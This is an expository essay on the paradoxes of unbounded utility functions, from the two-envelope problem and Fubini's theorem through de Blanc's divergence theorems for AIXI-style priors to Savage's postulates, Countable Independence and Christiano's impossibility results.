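Switching gains 10% on average. If A contains 1, then B must contain 2, so you would want to switch whatever you found in A. By symmetry, someone who looked in B would want to switch to A whatever they found.

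The following table gives the gain from switching, B − A, multiplied by its probability:

| | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 4 | B = 8 | B = 16 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | | 1/6 | | | | 1/6 |
| A = 2 | −1/6 | | 2/9 | | | 1/18 |
| A = 4 | | −2/9 | | 8/27 | | 2/27 |
| A = 8 | | | −8/27 | | 32/81 | 8/81 |

Every row total is positive. The running total up to the row A = 2ᵏ is (1/6)(4/3)ᵏ, so adding by rows gives ∞. Every column total is negative, and adding by columns gives −∞. Grouping the entries by the total amount in the two envelopes gives 0, because each gain cancels an equal loss. If there were a largest possible amount, the last row would contain only a loss. For example, if the smaller amount is never above 4, the last row is −8/27, which cancels the total of the rows before it.

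Clark and Shackel point out that the conflicting sums can be finite. In their example, the smaller amount is 1 with probability 1/6, and for n ≥ 1 the probability of 2ⁿ is 4⁻ⁿ plus half the probability of 2ⁿ⁻¹. The expected gain is 7/12 if the terms are added by rows, −7/12 if by columns and 0 if by totals. They argue that 0 is correct because only the grouping by totals preserves the symmetry between the envelopes.

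In *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, Ackermans (2025) replies that the expected gain is undefined, and "there are zero ways to calculate an undefined quantity". Exchanging the labels A and B turns every gain into an equally likely loss, so the positive and negative parts of B − A have the same expectation. If this expectation is finite, the expected gain is 0, and if it is infinite, as it is for Broome's prior, the expected gain is undefined. Symmetry is a good reason to be indifferent between the unopened envelopes even when the expected gain is undefined.

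Ackermans also proves that this paradox requires an infinite mean. After seeing x, switching is favourable only if the probability that the smaller amount is x is more than half the probability that it is x/2. Multiplying each probability by its amount shows that x then contributes more to the mean than x/2 does. If this is true every time the amount doubles, the contributions keep growing and the mean is infinite.

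### When the order of averaging doesn't matter

Two theorems give conditions under which such conflicts can't arise. Let X and Y be two unknown quantities, and let u(X, Y) be measurable as a function of the pair. We can average u over Y given each value of X and then over X, average in the opposite order, or integrate over both at once.

Tonelli's theorem implies that all three calculations give the same answer, possibly infinite, if u is never negative. Fubini's theorem implies that they give the same finite answer if E|u| is finite. The proof of Tonelli's theorem extends the result from simple functions to nonnegative ones by monotone convergence, as for averages over hypotheses. Fubini's theorem follows by applying Tonelli's to u⁺ and u⁻ and subtracting. The subtraction also works if only one of E(u⁺) and E(u⁻) is finite, so the calculations can disagree only if the expected utility is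 undefined.

In practice, we can use Tonelli's theorem to check Fubini's condition, by averaging |u| in whichever order is easier. For the envelopes, |B − A| is the smaller amount, and its expectation is

1/3 + 4/9 + 16/27 + … = ∞.

Fubini's theorem therefore does not apply to the gain from switching. For the coin of unknown bias, both calculations gave ∞ because 2ᵀ is never negative, so Tonelli's theorem applies.

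The argument for switching before you look assumes that if B has the higher expected utility given every possible amount in A, it also has the higher expected utility overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* calls this principle expectation conglomerability. Countable additivity guarantees the principle for bounded gambles, but not for unbounded ones. Here E(A) and E(B) are both infinite, so neither is larger.

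*The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (Chalmers, 2002) gives a simpler example. Two envelopes, A and B, each contain the prize from a separate St Petersburg game. Any amount you find in A is finite, while the expected amount in B is still infinite, so you will want to switch whatever you find. But before you look, you have no reason to prefer either envelope. Chalmers suggests that this kind of reasoning may be valid when all expectations are finite and the series converge absolutely, and asks what the weakest sufficient condition is. By the theorems above, it is enough that the positive or negative part of the gain from switching has finite expectation.

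### Should you switch after looking?

Once you have seen the amount in A, the expected utility of switching is finite, and under Broome's prior it is higher than that of keeping A. Clark and Shackel nevertheless think it would be rational to ignore what you saw. They imagine two players who each look in one envelope and pay a fraction of their expected gain to swap. Both expect to profit, but they can't both do so because the swap creates no money.

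Suppose you always switch and pay a fee of 5% of what you found in A. Whatever that amount is, this has a higher expected utility than keeping A. But B has the same distribution as A, so before you look, the plan has a clearly worse distribution of payoffs than always keeping A, because it offers the same prospects minus the fee.

Ackermans traces the conflict to a principle proposed by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, that an option's current value should equal the expectation of its future value. One must give up either this principle or priors like Broome's. The conditional calculation contains no error, so an agent that follows it is committed to paying the fee.

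Without a fee, there is also no best rule for when to switch. Suppose you switch only if A contains at most 2ᵏ. The difference in payoff between this rule and never switching is bounded, so its expectation is well defined and equals the running total (1/6)(4/3)ᵏ, which is about 3 for k = 10 and 53 for k = 20. Each higher threshold is better than the last, but always switching gives the same distribution of payoffs as never switching.

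### Any unbounded utility function allows a divergent act

The games so far use carefully chosen payoffs, but we can construct a similar act for any utility function that is unbounded above. For each n, choose a consequence cₙ with utility at least 2ⁿ, which exists because the utilities have no upper bound. Let the act g yield cₙ when the first 1 of a fair coin comes at position n, and some fixed consequence on the all-zero sequence. The act is measurable because its consequence depends only on T. Its expected utility is

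u(c₁)/2 + u(c₂)/4 + u(c₃)/8 + … ≥ 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

If utility is also unbounded below, we can choose consequences dₙ with utility at most −2ⁿ. Then an act that yields cₙ for odd n and dₙ for even n has an undefined expected utility. If utility lies between −M and M, every measurable act has an expected utility between −M and M. So if the agent can choose any consequence for each of these events, all measurable acts have finite expected utilities exactly when utility is bounded.

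The same argument works with a biased coin. We need only an infinite list of disjoint events with positive probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃, … and a utility with no upper bound, so that we can choose cₙ with utility at least 1/qₙ. The events may be extremely unlikely, and the utility may grow as slowly as we like.

The argument that an unbounded utility function leads to infinite expected utility assumes that consequences can be assigned to states freely. Savage's theory allows this, since every function from states to consequences counts as an act. If the available policies are limited, they can all have finite expected utility even when the utility function is unbounded. For example, suppose an agent writes a sequence of bits and its utility is T, the position of the first 1. If at every step it must write a 1 with probability at least 0.1, no policy has an expected utility above 10.

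But if the agent controls the bits and can randomise freely, it can create a divergent policy itself. It writes a 1 at step n with probability 1/(n + 1), as long as it has written only zeros so far. The probability that T exceeds n is then

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

By the level formula, the expected utility is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … = ∞, although the agent almost surely writes a 1 eventually and gets a finite utility.

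## Why does unbounded utility diverge when every computable hypothesis is possible?

In the St Petersburg game, the utility 2ᵀ has infinite expectation because the prizes double as fast as their probabilities halve. Smaller prizes, such as T, have finite expectation. But if an agent gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis, its expected utility can be infinite even if utility grows more slowly than log log T.

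### Priors over all computable environments

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence with a weighted average of all computable predictors. AIXI applies the same idea to environments that respond to an agent's actions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AIXI's prior makes simpler environments and reward functions exponentially more likely. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) numbers all the Turing machines that describe environments and has the ith machine add 2^(-K(i)) to the prior probability of its environment. Here K(i), the Kolmogorov complexity of i, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs i. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at or below 1.

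No algorithm can calculate K(i) for every i, because it would have to know which of the shorter programs ever halt. But an upper bound is easy to find. A program can simply spell out i in binary, after announcing how many digits to expect. This takes at most 2 log₂ i + 1 bits, plus a constant c for the instructions, so the weight of machine i is at least

2^(-c-1) / i².

The prior is therefore uncomputable but has a computable lower bound. The same is true of Solomonoff's prior for sequences, which, as Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, notes, an algorithm can approximate from below but not estimate to a known accuracy. (Some machines stop producing percepts, which makes these priors semimeasures, but the following arguments need only deterministic environments that never stop.)

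### De Blanc's two theorems

The first theorem comes from de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2018), which first appeared in 2007. An agent submits a whole number k to an unknown environment h and receives the number h(k). It has already tried finitely many inputs. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Every computable function that agrees with the results so far has positive probability.
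- Some algorithm takes the number of any program and returns a lower bound on the probability of the function it computes. The bound must be positive whenever that function is one of the agent's hypotheses.
- The absolute value of the utility function is at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

For any input the agent has not tried, infinitely many terms of the expected-utility series then have absolute value at least 1. The series can't converge, because the terms of a convergent series tend to zero.

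The second theorem, which de Blanc proved in 2009, is about repeated interaction, with utility defined on the whole infinite sequence of percepts. The assumptions about the prior are the same, but the utility function need not be computable, only "computably unbounded from above". This means that an algorithm can read finite strings of percepts and, for some of them, output a whole number that is a lower bound on the utility of every infinite sequence beginning with that string. These lower bounds must have no upper limit.

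The utility 2ᵀ meets this condition. The algorithm outputs 2ᵀ when it reads a string that contains a 1, and outputs nothing when it reads a string of zeros. By the theorem, the expected utility of every policy is either ∞ or undefined. If both a utility function and its negative meet the condition, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

### Why some hypotheses promise so much

The proof compares two rates of growth. Number all the programs that take no input and may output a whole number, and let B(n) be the largest output of any of the first n programs, ignoring those that never halt. B resembles the Busy Beaver numbers that Tibor Radó defined in 1962.

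For every computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. If this happened only finitely often, we could add a constant to f to get a computable function F that is larger than B everywhere. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number in its calculations, so some program m outputs F(m). But B(m) is at least as large as the output of program m, so B(m) ≥ F(m), which contradicts the choice of F.

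Next, we turn each program n into an environment G(n), which runs program n until the program outputs a number N. G(n) then searches for a string of percepts that fits everything observed so far and has a guaranteed utility of at least N. The search can try all strings in parallel, and it succeeds because the guarantees have no upper limit. G(n) gives the agent this string, followed by zeros forever, whatever the agent does. If program n never halts, G(n) never produces a percept, but we can still write down the code for G(n), so an algorithm can calculate G(n)'s program number.

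Let ρ(G(n)) be the computable lower bound on the probability of this environment, and let q(n) be the largest of the numbers 1/ρ(G(1)), …, 1/ρ(G(n)). We leave out values where the bound is zero or negative, which may happen for code that doesn't define an environment. The function q is computable, so B(n) > q(n) for infinitely many n. For each of these n, some program m ≤ n outputs B(n). The environment G(m) then has utility at least B(n) and probability at least 1/q(n), so it contributes more than 1 to the expected utility.

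Infinitely many different environments appear this way, because B(n) grows without limit and each environment yields only a finite utility. The positive part of the utility therefore has infinite expectation. Since these environments ignore the agent's actions, this holds for every policy.

The choice of prior doesn't matter as long as it has a computable lower bound. Some results about AIXI do depend on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions a "dogmatic" prior that is universal but strongly favours the hypothesis that any departure from some arbitrary policy leads to zero reward forever. An agent with this prior may never learn to act optimally.

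### A very slow utility function

There is a shorter argument for AIXI's weights. Let L(T) be the number of times one has to take the base-2 logarithm of T before the result is at most 1. L is 1 at T = 2, 2 at T = 4, 3 at T = 16, 4 at T = 65,536, and still only 5 at T = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits. Under the fair-coin measure, the expected value of L(T) is about 0.81.

Let t(N) be the Nth number in the list 2, 4, 16, 65,536, …, and consider the hypothesis that the first 1 comes at position t(N) and that zeros follow forever. A short program can generate this sequence from N, so its prior probability is at least a constant times 2^(-K(N)). According to *Information vs Dimension* (2024), 2^(-K(N)) is in turn at least a constant times the probability of N under any computable distribution. One such distribution gives N the probability 1/(N(N + 1)). The hypothesis has utility N, so for some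 constant c > 0 it contributes at least

c × N × 1/(N(N + 1)) = c/(N + 1).

The sum of these contributions over all N is infinite.

This argument doesn't work for every prior that de Blanc's theorems cover. In his example, the ith program has weight 2⁻ⁱ, up to a constant factor. A 20-bit program is numbered around one million, so its weight is about 2 to the power −1,000,000. If the number of the program for t(N) grows in proportion to N, the contributions of these programs have a finite sum. The expected value of L(T) is still infinite, but only because some short programs output values of N that are enormous relative to the programs' length.

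We can also state the problem in terms of the prior alone. Let R(n) be the prior probability that a 1 appears, but only after position n. R(n) tends to zero, but no computable function that tends to zero stays above it for every n. If one did, an algorithm could find positions s₁ < s₂ < s₃ < … with R(sₙ) < 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose utility is the number of these positions that come before the first 1, or 0 if there is no 1. Its expectation is R(s₁) + R(s₂) + …, which is less than 1. But this utility function is computably unbounded from above, so its expectation should be infinite, contradicting the assumption that such a computable function exists.

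### Why more observations don't help

Evidence eliminates the strange hypotheses that make false predictions, but the proof requires only those that fit the data. A deterministic hypothesis that fits the data predicted them with certainty, so conditioning divides its probability by the prior probability of the data, which is at most 1. If the data had prior probability 0.01, for example, the probability of a surviving hypothesis could rise from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷. A surviving hypothesis that contributed at least 1 before the observation therefore still contributes at least 1 afterwards.

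Enough hypotheses always remain consistent with the observations to make expected utility diverge, because a program can store everything observed so far and then do something else. One such hypothesis is that the known laws of physics hold on every day except one in the future.

Learning otherwise works well under these priors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that Solomonoff's distribution "merges strongly" with every computable measure, meaning its probabilities for all future events converge to the true ones. If the true sequence is all zeros, the agent becomes almost certain that no 1 will ever appear, but its expected value for L(T) is still infinite after every finite number of zeros. Convergence of probabilities ensures that expected utilities converge when the utility function is bounded, but not when it is unbounded.

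An observation can also help by determining the utility. Once a 1 appears, T is known and the expected utility is finite. This is consistent with De Blanc's theorem, which requires the utility to be computably unbounded on the sequences that are still possible.

Every utility function with finite values has some history after which the theorem no longer applies. If there were no such history, we could start with a string that guarantees a utility of at least 1, extend it to one that guarantees at least 2, and so on. The resulting infinite sequence would have a utility greater than every whole number, which is impossible because the function's values are finite. But the agent may never see such a history, and in the all-zeros world it never does.

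### Computable utilities on Cantor space

Every computable utility function on Cantor space is continuous and therefore bounded, so there are no unbounded computable utility functions for the second theorem to rule out.

A program that reads the bits in order and always halts with a whole number can't have arbitrarily long runs. If it did, then by the compactness argument some infinite sequence would keep it running forever. The program therefore reads at most n bits, for some fixed n, and has at most 2ⁿ possible outputs.

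This argument does not apply to the utility 2ᵀ because of the all-zero sequence. Suppose the utility of that sequence is 0. After a thousand zeros, the utility could still be 0, or it could be more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. However many more zeros follow, an algorithm can never rule out a larger value, so it can calculate 2ᵀ on every sequence except this one. Giving the all-zero sequence the value ∞ would restore a kind of continuity, but the sequence is computable and so has positive probability, which would by itself make expected utility infinite.

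De Blanc allows infinitely many possible percepts. If each percept is a whole number, the first percept is an unbounded computable utility function. With finitely many possible percepts, however, sequences of them can be encoded in bits, so the theorem applies only to utility functions that are discontinuous somewhere.

Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* gives a reason to expect computable agents to have continuous utilities. A simple gamble gives rational probabilities to finitely many outcomes from a suitable countable list, such as the sequences in Cantor space that end in zeros forever. Suppose an agent's preferences between gambles are continuous, satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and allow an algorithm to list everything strictly better and everything strictly worse than each simple gamble. Then the agent maximises the expectation of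 a computable, continuous utility function. On Cantor space this function is bounded, so an agent whose utility is 2ᵀ can't have such preferences.

### An attempted counterexample

Some readers have doubted the first theorem because it seems easy to find an unbounded utility with a finite expectation. One attempt takes U(n) = n and considers the hypotheses

fᵢ(k) = (2(1 − 2⁻ᵏ))ⁱ for i = 1, 2, 3, …

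with probabilities 3/4ⁱ, which add up to 1. The expected utility is 1 for the input k = 1 and 1.8 for k = 2. Since fᵢ(k) is always below 2ⁱ, the expected utility is less than

3 × (2/4 + 4/16 + 8/64 + …) = 3

for every input. (The values aren't all whole numbers, but rounding them down would fix this.)

The calculation is correct, but the list of hypotheses is too short. If f₄ fits the inputs tried so far, so does a function that agrees with f₄ on those inputs and returns something completely different on all others. The theorem requires every such computable function to have positive probability. The attempted counterexample assigns them all probability zero, although no observation has ruled them out.

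Another attempt to avoid divergence keeps every computable function as a hypothesis but gives less probability to functions that yield larger utilities. The ith function has a weight of 2⁻ⁱ divided by 1 + M, where M is the largest absolute utility that it yields on inputs 1 to i. For any input, the ith term of the expected-utility series is then at most 2⁻ⁱ in absolute value, up to a constant factor, for all but finitely many i. The expected utility is therefore finite, even though every computable function has positive probability.

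This prior violates only the assumption about a computable lower bound. To compute the bound for a program, we would need to know how much utility its outputs yield, and the program may never produce any output. So the divergence requires both that we consider every computable hypothesis and that the hypotheses' probabilities don't fall too quickly as their utilities grow.

A prior based on description length always meets this requirement, since a short program can describe an enormous number. The alternative is to make an agent's beliefs depend on its utility function. Two agents with the same evidence but different utility functions would then assign different probabilities to the same environment, and each would find a hypothesis less credible because more was at stake.

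### Which assumption should go?

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the divergence and calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest. A bounded function guarantees a finite expectation under every prior, but large improvements eventually add very little utility. If utility is T/(T + 1), for example, moving the first 1 from position 100 to position 1,000,000 adds less than 0.01.

The standard version of AIXI already has a bounded utility function. Its core assumptions include a time horizon or a discounting scheme, as *From AGI to ASI* explains, and its rewards are usually bounded. Discounting alone doesn't guarantee a finite expected utility, because if a single reward can be arbitrarily large, the expected value of even the first reward may be infinite.

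The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. Suppose the ith hypothesis has probability 2⁻ⁱ and puts the first 1 at position T = 2ⁱ. The expected value of √T is about 2.41, but the expected value of T is infinite because every hypothesis contributes 1 to the sum. Using a smaller set of hypotheses therefore keeps expected utility finite only if the utility function grows slowly enough. It also permanently excludes some computable environments, since conditioning can't raise a probability from zero.

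The theorem does not cover utility functions that depend on the world instead of the agent's percepts, and De Blanc says only that the result would then depend on the utility function. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* argues that expected utility still diverges for an agent that cares about states of the world, such as a total utilitarian, because short programs can describe worlds of enormous value. It describes a program that contains a copy of all past observations, specifies a number m and produces a world whose utility is proportional to f(m), where f grows quickly. Specifying m takes about log₂ m bits, so the prior probability of this world is roughly a constant divided by m, and the sum of f(m)/m is infinite. The program also needs a few more bits to indicate where m ends, but a faster-growing f makes up for this.

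### Kolmogorov complexity as a utility function

The remaining option is an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. He states that this utility is unbounded but has a finite expectation under any policy.

The theorem doesn't apply to this utility because no algorithm can find, for every m, a string whose continuations all have complexity above m. If one could, a program could run that algorithm and print the string it found, followed by zeros. The program would need only about 2 log₂ m bits to specify m, plus a constant, so for large m the resulting sequence would have complexity far below m, contradicting the assumption.

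Whether the expectation is finite depends on the prior. Take de Blanc's own example, with weights proportional to 2⁻ⁱ, and a computable policy. A program that contains i and the policy can print the percepts that environment i produces, so their complexity is at most 2 log₂ i plus a constant. The sum of 2⁻ⁱ log₂ i over all i is about 0.73, so the expected complexity is finite. (The policy has to be computable. If an environment repeats the agent's actions back as percepts, an uncomputable policy produces a sequence that no program prints.)

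This is a case of a general connection between expected complexity and entropy, the average of log₂(1/p) over outcomes with probability p. *Information vs Dimension* shows that if a computable distribution on the whole numbers has finite entropy, the expected complexity of its outcomes equals that entropy up to a constant. Weights of 2⁻ⁱ have an entropy of 2 bits.

With AIXI's weights, the claim is false. For each finite string s, consider an environment that outputs s in a code that marks its end, then outputs zeros forever. Its weight is at least a constant times 2^(-K(s)), and the complexity of its percepts is at least K(s) minus a constant. The expected complexity is therefore infinite if the sum of K(s) × 2^(-K(s)) over all strings is infinite. Apart from a constant factor, this sum is the entropy of a universal distribution. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal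 probability* (Tadaki, 2008) proves that this entropy is infinite.

The proof uses the fact that, up to a constant factor, 2^(-K(s)) is at least as large as any other set of weights with a finite total that an algorithm can approximate from below. Suppose the sum had a finite value d. For all but finitely many strings, K(s) × 2^(-K(s)) can be approximated from below, because an algorithm can approximate K(s) from above and x × 2⁻ˣ falls as x grows. For some constant b, we would then have

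K(s) × 2^(-K(s)) ≤ b × 2^(-K(s))

for all of these strings, and so K(s) ≤ b. But only finitely many strings have a complexity of at most b. Tadaki proves the same for much slower functions of complexity. Even L(K(s)), with L the repeated logarithm from before, has an infinite sum when weighted by 2^(-K(s)).

Other uncomputable utilities have finite expectations under AIXI's prior. For a fixed policy, let R(n) again be the probability that the first 1 comes after position n. Choose positions s₁ < s₂ < … such that R(sₙ) < 2⁻ⁿ for each n. Let utility be the number of these positions that come before the first 1, or 0 if there is no 1. This utility is unbounded, and its expectation is less than 1. The positions exist because R(n) tends to zero, but no algorithm can list them, so an artificial agent could not calculate its own utility even after seeing the first 1.

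## Do axioms of rational preference require bounded utility?

Any unbounded utility function gives some gambles an infinite or undefined expected utility. One way to avoid this is to argue that a rational agent's utility function must be bounded. Decision theorists usually derive utility functions from axioms about preferences. Whether those axioms imply bounded utility depends mainly on which gambles the agent has to rank.

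### Lotteries with finitely many outcomes

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, in its usual form, concerns lotteries with known probabilities and finitely many outcomes. It assumes that an agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness) and that its ranking is transitive. If the agent prefers Y to X, it must keep that preference when both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportions (independence). If Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z must be exactly as good as Y (continuity). An agent that satisfies these four axioms maximises the expected value of some utility function.

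The utility function can be unbounded. For example, an agent can rank finite lotteries over T, the position of the first 1, by the expected value of 2ᵀ. This expected value is always finite, and the ranking satisfies all four axioms.

The axioms only weakly constrain how an agent values lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, even if we apply the axioms to those lotteries too. Spinu and Wakker (2012), in *Expected Utility without Continuity*, note that the values of infinite lotteries can in principle differ from their expected utilities. For example, suppose an agent considers all probability distributions of T for which 2ⁿP(T = n) tends to a limit as n grows, and values each one at E(T) plus this limit. The limit is 0 for every finite lottery, so the agent ranks finite lotteries by expected T. But it values the fair-coin lottery at 2 + 1 = 3 instead of 2. The value of a mixture is still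 the weighted average of the values of its parts, so the agent satisfies all four axioms.

If the agent must rank all lotteries with countably many outcomes, and improving some prizes never makes a lottery worse, then utility must be bounded. Otherwise, some lottery X yields utility of at least 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ for every n. Under the axioms, X has a real value V. Replacing all prizes after the Nth with an outcome of utility 0 gives a lottery that is no better than X and has expected utility of at least N. So V is at least N for every N, which is impossible. Spinu and Wakker cite a 2011 theorem by Freddy Delbaen, Samuel Drapeau and Michael Kupper, which derives expected utility and boundedness from assumptions of this kind.

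### Savage's seventh postulate

Savage's theory is not restricted to finite lotteries, because it counts every function from states to consequences as an act. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), the first six of its seven postulates (P1 to P6) are enough to derive expected utility for acts with finitely many consequences, and Savage added P7 to cover all other acts.

Under P7, if an act f is worse than every consequence that an act g could yield, then f is not better than g. The same holds with "better" and "worse" exchanged, and when both acts are restricted to some event.

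Fishburn (1970) proves in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* that the postulates imply bounded utility. We can follow the proof using the St Petersburg game. Let f yield utility 2ᵀ under a fair coin, and let g yield the same utility, except 3 instead of 2 when the first toss is a 1.

First, f is better than any sure consequence c. If we cap the prizes at 2ᴺ, the capped act has finitely many consequences and an expected utility of N + 1, so for large enough N it is better than c. By P7, f is at least as good as the capped act, because every consequence of f is better than the cap wherever the cap applies. The same argument shows that g is better than c.

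In particular, f is better than every consequence of g, so by P7 g is not better than f. Likewise, g is better than every consequence of f, so f is not better than g. The two acts must therefore be equally good. But g yields more than f when the first toss is a 1 and the same otherwise, so the earlier postulates imply that g is better, which is a contradiction. Fishburn's general proof uses any consequences with utilities above 2, 4, 8 and so on. A mirror-image argument shows that utility is also bounded below.

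When Savage published his theory in 1954, he believed that his postulates allowed unbounded utility. Fishburn recounts that he and Savage discovered the mistake some years later. Savage had stated the expected-utility formula only for acts whose utility is bounded, but the formula covers every act because the postulates imply that utility is bounded.

The proof of boundedness relies on the availability of f and g as well as on P7. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) attributes boundedness to the assumption that all acts are available, together with infinitely many disjoint events that the agent considers possible.

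### Better than itself

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue for a different axiom, which extends von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom to infinite mixtures. They call it Countable Independence. Let X₁, X₂, … and Y₁, Y₂, … be lotteries, and let p₁, p₂, … be probabilities that add up to 1. If each Yᵢ is at least as good as Xᵢ, then the mixture

p₁Y₁ + p₂Y₂ + p₃Y₃ + …

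is at least as good as the same mixture of the Xᵢ. If some Yᵢ with positive probability is also better than Xᵢ, then the mixture of the Yᵢ is better.

The Countable Sure-Thing Principle is the corresponding axiom for acts. It applies to any division of the states into countably many events of positive probability. If act B is at least as good as act A given each event, then B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also better given at least one event, then B is better overall. With finitely many events, this is essentially Savage's sure-thing principle.

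Now let X be a St Petersburg lottery with prizes x₁, x₂, x₃, … worth 2, 4, 8 and so on. Like Savage's act f, X is better than each of its prizes. We can write it as a mixture in two ways:

X = ½x₁ + ¼x₂ + ⅛x₃ + …

X = ½X + ¼X + ⅛X + …

The second line replaces every prize with X, which is better than each of them. By Countable Independence, the second mixture is better than the first. But both are X, so X would have to be better than itself.

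Adding infinite utilities doesn't help. The St Petersburg lottery is better than every finite prize. But any sure outcome better than every finite prize is also better than the lottery, because the lottery always pays a finite prize. So no sure outcome is exactly as good as the lottery, whether we measure utility with real numbers, infinite numbers or anything else.

### Paying to avoid information

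Russell and Isaacs describe what can happen to an agent that violates these principles. Lin, whose utility equals her money, owns a ticket A for a St Petersburg game. Someone across town offers her $100 and a ticket B for a separate St Petersburg game in exchange for A. The trip costs $50, but Lin goes because B plus $50 is better than A. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid $16. She now prefers to keep A, which is worth more to her than $116 or any other finite amount, so she goes home with A and $50 less. The same would have happened whatever B had paid, so she would have been $50 richer in every case if she had stayed at home.

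An agent that foresees its own change of mind has a different problem. Suppose Lin will learn what A has paid and then have the chance to swap it for B at a cost of $100. She knows she will swap, whatever she learns. She now prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100, so she would pay $50 to avoid learning the result and being offered the swap. But she could keep A for free by learning the result and declining the swap.

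Lin would also reject good advice. If a friend with the same beliefs and preferences as Lin knew what B had paid, and could only tell her what to do, the friend would always advise her to keep A. Before learning the result herself, Lin would want to ignore this advice.

Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for Savage's finite principle are equally good reasons for the countable one. A standard argument for the finite principle is that following it avoids strategies that are certain to turn out worse than an available alternative, and this argument does not require a question to have finitely many answers.

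Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rationality doesn't always require avoiding such strategies in infinite cases. One of their reasons is that every available strategy may be worse than some other, as in the problem of choosing when to act. Russell and Isaacs reply that this isn't Lin's situation, because no other strategy is certain to beat staying at home. Another of the 2004 reasons is that an agent can't control its future self, so a series of reasonable choices may end badly. If this excuses Lin, it also excuses agents who violate the finite principle.

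### Several levels of value

Countable Independence doesn't quite imply that utility is a bounded real number. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries over binary sequences by the probability that the first bit is 1. It uses the second bit only to break ties, the third only to break the remaining ties, and so on. This agent wouldn't accept even a slightly lower chance that the first bit is 1 in exchange for any improvement in the later bits. Its preferences satisfy Countable Independence, but no real-valued utility function represents them.

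Russell and Isaacs present a theorem that all complete and transitive preferences satisfying Countable Independence can be represented by giving each outcome a sequence of utilities between −1 and 1. The agent compares two lotteries by their expected utilities at the first place in the sequence where these differ. The sequence can continue beyond all the finite places. If it has only one place, this is ordinary expected utility with a bounded utility function.

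The priorities can't be reversed so that each bit is infinitely more important than the one before. Let xₙ be the sequence whose only 1 is in the nth place. A lottery that gives every xₙ some probability would be better than each of them, because it includes a chance of xₙ₊₁. It would then have to be better than itself, like the St Petersburg lottery.

By the theorem, Countable Independence also holds exactly when ordinary independence holds and there is no infinite sequence of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. Y is at least twice as good as X, relative to a baseline Z, if an even chance of Y or Z is at least as good as X. This definition uses only preferences, so it doesn't require a utility function.

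Russell and Isaacs are not sure that we should accept these limits, and write, "To be honest, we're not sure what to think." They quote an example about Methuselah. For any chance, however small, there is an extension of his life long enough that he prefers that chance of getting it to a sure dollar. His preferences seem reasonable, but they require unbounded utility. For comparison, suppose an agent's utility for n extra years of life is n/(n + 100), which never reaches 1. One extra year is worth 1/101, or about 0.0099, so the agent prefers one sure year to a 0.9% chance of any number of years, even a trillion.

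### Christiano's impossibility results

In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proved similar results without assuming that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries. In the simplest one, the agent has preferences over all lotteries with countably many outcomes, no lottery is better than itself, and two further conditions hold:

- **Unbounded utilities.** There are outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂, … such that each xₖ is worse than an even chance of x₀ or xₖ₊₁.
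- **Dominance.** If we replace every part of a mixture with a better lottery, the mixture gets better.

These conditions are inconsistent. Consider the lottery

X = ½x₀ + ¼x₁ + ⅛x₂ + …

and replace each xₖ with an even chance of x₀ or xₖ₊₁. Each replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than X. In the new lottery, x₀ has half the total probability. The probability of x₁ is half of the ½ that x₀ had before, which is ¼, and the probability of x₂ is half of ¼, which is ⅛. The new lottery is therefore X again.

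Someone might give up this dominance condition and treat all infinitely good lotteries as equally good. This won't work if there are also arbitrarily bad outcomes. Suppose an agent ranks finite lotteries by expected utility, and consider the utility (−3)ᵀ⁻¹ under a fair coin. The possible prizes are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on. We can group the values of T in two ways:

| Groups | Expected utility given each group |
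|---|---|
| T = 1 or 2, T = 3 or 4, T = 5 or 6, … | −1/3, −3, −27, … |
| T = 1, T = 2 or 3, T = 4 or 5, … | 1, 1, 9, … |

With the first grouping, the gamble is a mixture of finite lotteries that are all worse than a sure 0. With the second, it is a mixture of finite lotteries that are all at least as good as a sure 1. A much weaker dominance condition now suffices, namely that if every part of a mixture is at least as good as a given sure outcome, then so is the mixture, and likewise with "at most as good". The gamble is then at most as good as 0 and at least as good as 1, so by transitivity 0 is at least as good as 1, which is a contradiction.

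Christiano thought that someone committed to unbounded utility should perhaps stop describing uncertainty with probabilities. A less drastic reply is that these contradictions arise because utility isn't integrable, since they all involve a gamble for which the expected absolute value of utility is infinite. Suppose the agent ranks only gambles for which it is finite, and ranks them by expected utility. If a countable mixture belongs to this class, its expected utility is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts. The agent therefore satisfies Countable Independence whenever the mixtures belong to the class, even if its utility function is unbounded.

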